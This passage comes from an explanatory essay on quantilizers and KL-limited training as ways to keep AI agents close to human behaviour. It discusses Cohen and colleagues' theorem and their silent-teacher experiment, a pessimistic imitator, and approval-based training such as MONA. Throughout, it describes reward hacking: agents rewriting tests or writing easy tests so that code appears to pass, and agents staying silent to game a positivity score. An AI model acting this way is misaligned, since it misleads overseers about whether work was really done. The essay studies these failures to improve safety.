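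If the system erases the history between bugs, the base draws a new programmer for each bug. The limit rises to 125, and the agent rewrites the tests at least once in 14% of its runs. Real programmers are less consistent than this example assumes, so some variety would remain even with the full history.

The prompt also narrows down the author, though not always as the designer intends. A prompt that introduces a careful engineer's work also fits fiction about engineers and work by careless people who call themselves careful. A quantilizer that selects strongly among whole messages may be selecting an unusual kind of author. A message may score well because a gifted person could have written it, or because it resembles the work of a fictional AI that deceives its users. Both kinds of message are plausible text, but a trusted person would write only the first.

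### If the predictor is nearly certain

Taking this narrowing further leads to an objection to quantilizers. A very good predictor of a particular person in a particular situation might assign nearly all its probability to one action, leaving a quantilizer almost nothing to select from. With a worse predictor, the remaining variety may come from its errors rather than from the person.

Suppose a programmer would always patch the line that crashes, but the predictor gives this a probability of 99.9% and the other 0.1% to rewriting the tests, which scores higher. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 keeps all of that 0.1%, so it rewrites the tests in 10% of its runs. Its guarantee holds relative to the predictor but not relative to the programmer, who would never rewrite the tests.

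One reply is that the person could deliberately choose at random. But it isn't clear how to do this well, because the person would have to design the base distribution by hand, deciding which options to include and how likely to make each one.

A better reply is that people often fail to take a reasonable action only because it didn't occur to them. The designer could vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of a list of options or a random word the person has just read, and use the predictor's answers across these variations as the base distribution. This works only if the details are irrelevant to the decision. For example, varying the room's temperature would be a mistake if the person is deciding whether to wear a jacket.

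Instead of imitating people, a designer could use a base distribution that makes actions more likely the fewer side effects they have, by some measure. The ratio bound would still hold, but the designer would have no human track record as evidence that the new base is safe on average, and would have to rely entirely on the measure of side effects.

The objection also depends on the unit. Even if each token in the most likely 500-token message has a probability of 99%, the whole message has a probability of only 0.7%. A quantilizer over whole messages therefore has many messages to choose from, although much of the variety may be in wording rather than in what the person decides to do.

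### What an imitator can't rule out

A learned base may give some probability to things people would never do. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that even an ideal imitator makes the kind of error described above. The paper examines the common practice of training a language model by reward while penalizing its KL divergence from a base model that imitates people.

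An agent can have a small KL divergence from the imitator but a large one from the people being imitated. Suppose a person never takes a certain action, the imitator takes it once in 1,000 times, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. The agent's KL divergence from the imitator is zero, and the person's is only 0.001 nats. But the agent's KL divergence from the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes takes an action the person never takes.

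Their main theorem concerns a Bayesian imitator, an idealized predictor that averages the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the human behavior so far, giving shorter programs more weight. The theorem holds for any way of scoring the agent and any kind of event that has never happened before. Once the event happens, some policy can reach any target below the highest possible score while staying within a limited KL divergence from the imitator for the rest of the agent's life. The limit is roughly the number of bits of code needed to describe the score, the event and the target, plus a small constant. It doesn't grow with the length of the agent's life.

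The proof pairs each program with a twin that behaves identically until the event and pursues the highest score afterwards. The twin's code is longer only by the bits just described. Since the event has never happened, past behavior fits both equally well. If the extra code takes 20 bits, the twins together keep at least 2^−20, or about a millionth, of the total weight. After the event, the imitator therefore assigns at least that probability to pursuing the score at any cost, even if the people it imitates would never do so. An agent can then switch to that behavior with at most 20 bits of divergence.

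More human data helps very little. As the data grows, it comes to include the simplest new events, so the simplest one left takes more code to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

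#### The experiment with a silent teacher

To test whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The open model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's part and served as the agent's base. Another model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward was the sum of these scores. The conversation ended after 256 tokens. The researchers limited the agent's KL divergence for the whole conversation to either 10 or 20 nats.

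An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing, so that the student would say nothing back and many replies would fit into the conversation. They also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. They spent most of their budget at the beginning, because once the conversation contained several silences, the base model assigned a higher probability to more of them. The agents with 10 nats did the same with partial success.

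Ten nats can make a behavior certain only if the base model assigns it a probability of at least 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who stays silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." The base model probably overestimates how often people do this.

GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as a judge, preferred the base model's conversations to the 20-nat agents' 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat agents' 84.7%. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silences were about as frequent as in shorter ones with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the divergence per token was smaller. A low divergence per token is therefore weak evidence of safety.

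The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an agent using its budget to switch the base to a simple behavior that people would rarely show, but not that the highest-scoring behavior is usually simple, which the theorem's more alarming conclusions depend on. The theorem also concerns an ideal predictor that nobody can build, and the only harm in the experiment was a teacher being rude.

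#### Why a coarser unit doesn't help

The theorem already treats the agent's whole future as one choice, so moving from tokens to trajectories or policies doesn't avoid it. Replacing the KL limit with a ratio bound doesn't avoid it either. The imitator gives the twins' shared behavior a probability of at least 2^−20, so an agent that adopts it every time is at most 2^20 times as likely to do so as the imitator, and a ratio bound of 2^20 allows that.

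A quantilizer over whole lives with q = 0.01 is much safer, because it multiplies the one-in-a-million chance by at most 100. But this protection comes from gentle selection, and the one-in-a-million figure reflects the imitator's ignorance rather than any human tendency. A token-level quantilizer that keeps the top 90% gives less protection, because the limit on how much it can multiply the chance reaches 20 bits, a factor of about a million, after about 130 tokens.

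#### A more cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one, which keeps only the programs that are still reasonably credible given the human behavior so far and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose there are two possible actions and three credible programs. The programs give the first action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the second action 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The pessimistic imitator then takes the first action with probability 0 and the second with probability 0.8, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.2.

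If the imitator keeps the program that describes the trusted people, it never gives an action more probability than they do. Any limit relative to the imitator then also holds relative to the people, including a quantilizer's ratio bound if the quantilizer treats asking for help as a separate, safe option. The designer can make the probability of losing the right program as small as they like by having the imitator keep more programs, but the imitator then asks for help more often.

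Nobody knows how to build a good approximation of this imitator. Several separately trained models could stand in for the credible programs, but they might all make the same mistake. The system also needs someone available to help. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that requests for help become rare in the long run, but with a 1% chance of asking at each step, 95% of 300-step runs would still be interrupted. An agent held this close to human behavior may also never do much that people couldn't.

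### Judging steps and judging runs

Shorter units do have practical advantages. A reviewer can check one edit in a few minutes, and there are far more recorded human examples of single actions than of long projects. Zhao and colleagues' data include 5,768 shoppers whose histories link several visits and average 86 actions each. That makes about 498,000 actions but only 5,768 long trajectories, and the best 1% of those trajectories would be 58 examples.

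Having more actions than trajectories doesn't help much in estimating rare risks. If none of the 5,768 trajectories contained harm, a designer could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,900 such trajectories is harmful. Counting actions gives a limit of one in 166,000 per action, but over 86 actions this adds up to one in 1,900 again. Checking actions separately gives no limit on harm that comes from a combination of actions, such as a hundred sales that together cause a crash.

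Human records also don't always divide behavior into the same steps an agent takes. *SimTrace* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "granularity mismatch". A shopping log may record a search as one event, while an agent has to find the search box, type the words and submit them. Tokens have a similar problem, because most training text records what people published and leaves out what they deleted while writing.

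A designer who selects short steps can still avoid rewarding bad plans by scoring each step on whether a person approves of it rather than on the eventual outcome. In MONA, a training method that researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, an overseer judges how useful each step is likely to be. In one experiment, an agent wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy, while training with approval avoided this.

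The same idea would change the three-message version of the dishonest fix. When the score was a forecast of whether the tests would pass, changing the test's expected value ranked first, and the quantilizer did it half the time. A reviewer who sees that edit would probably rank it near the bottom. If the messages ranked above it hold at least 20% of the base probability, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 never makes the edit.

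Approval changes which steps the quantilizer favors, but the limits on successive steps still multiply, so the guarantee for the whole run is no tighter. Approval protects only when the reviewer notices the problem in the step itself. A reviewer without the running total would approve each of the hundred sales. A cautious reviewer may also reject a good step whose purpose only becomes clear later, so the agent misses some unusual but useful plans that selection by outcome could find.
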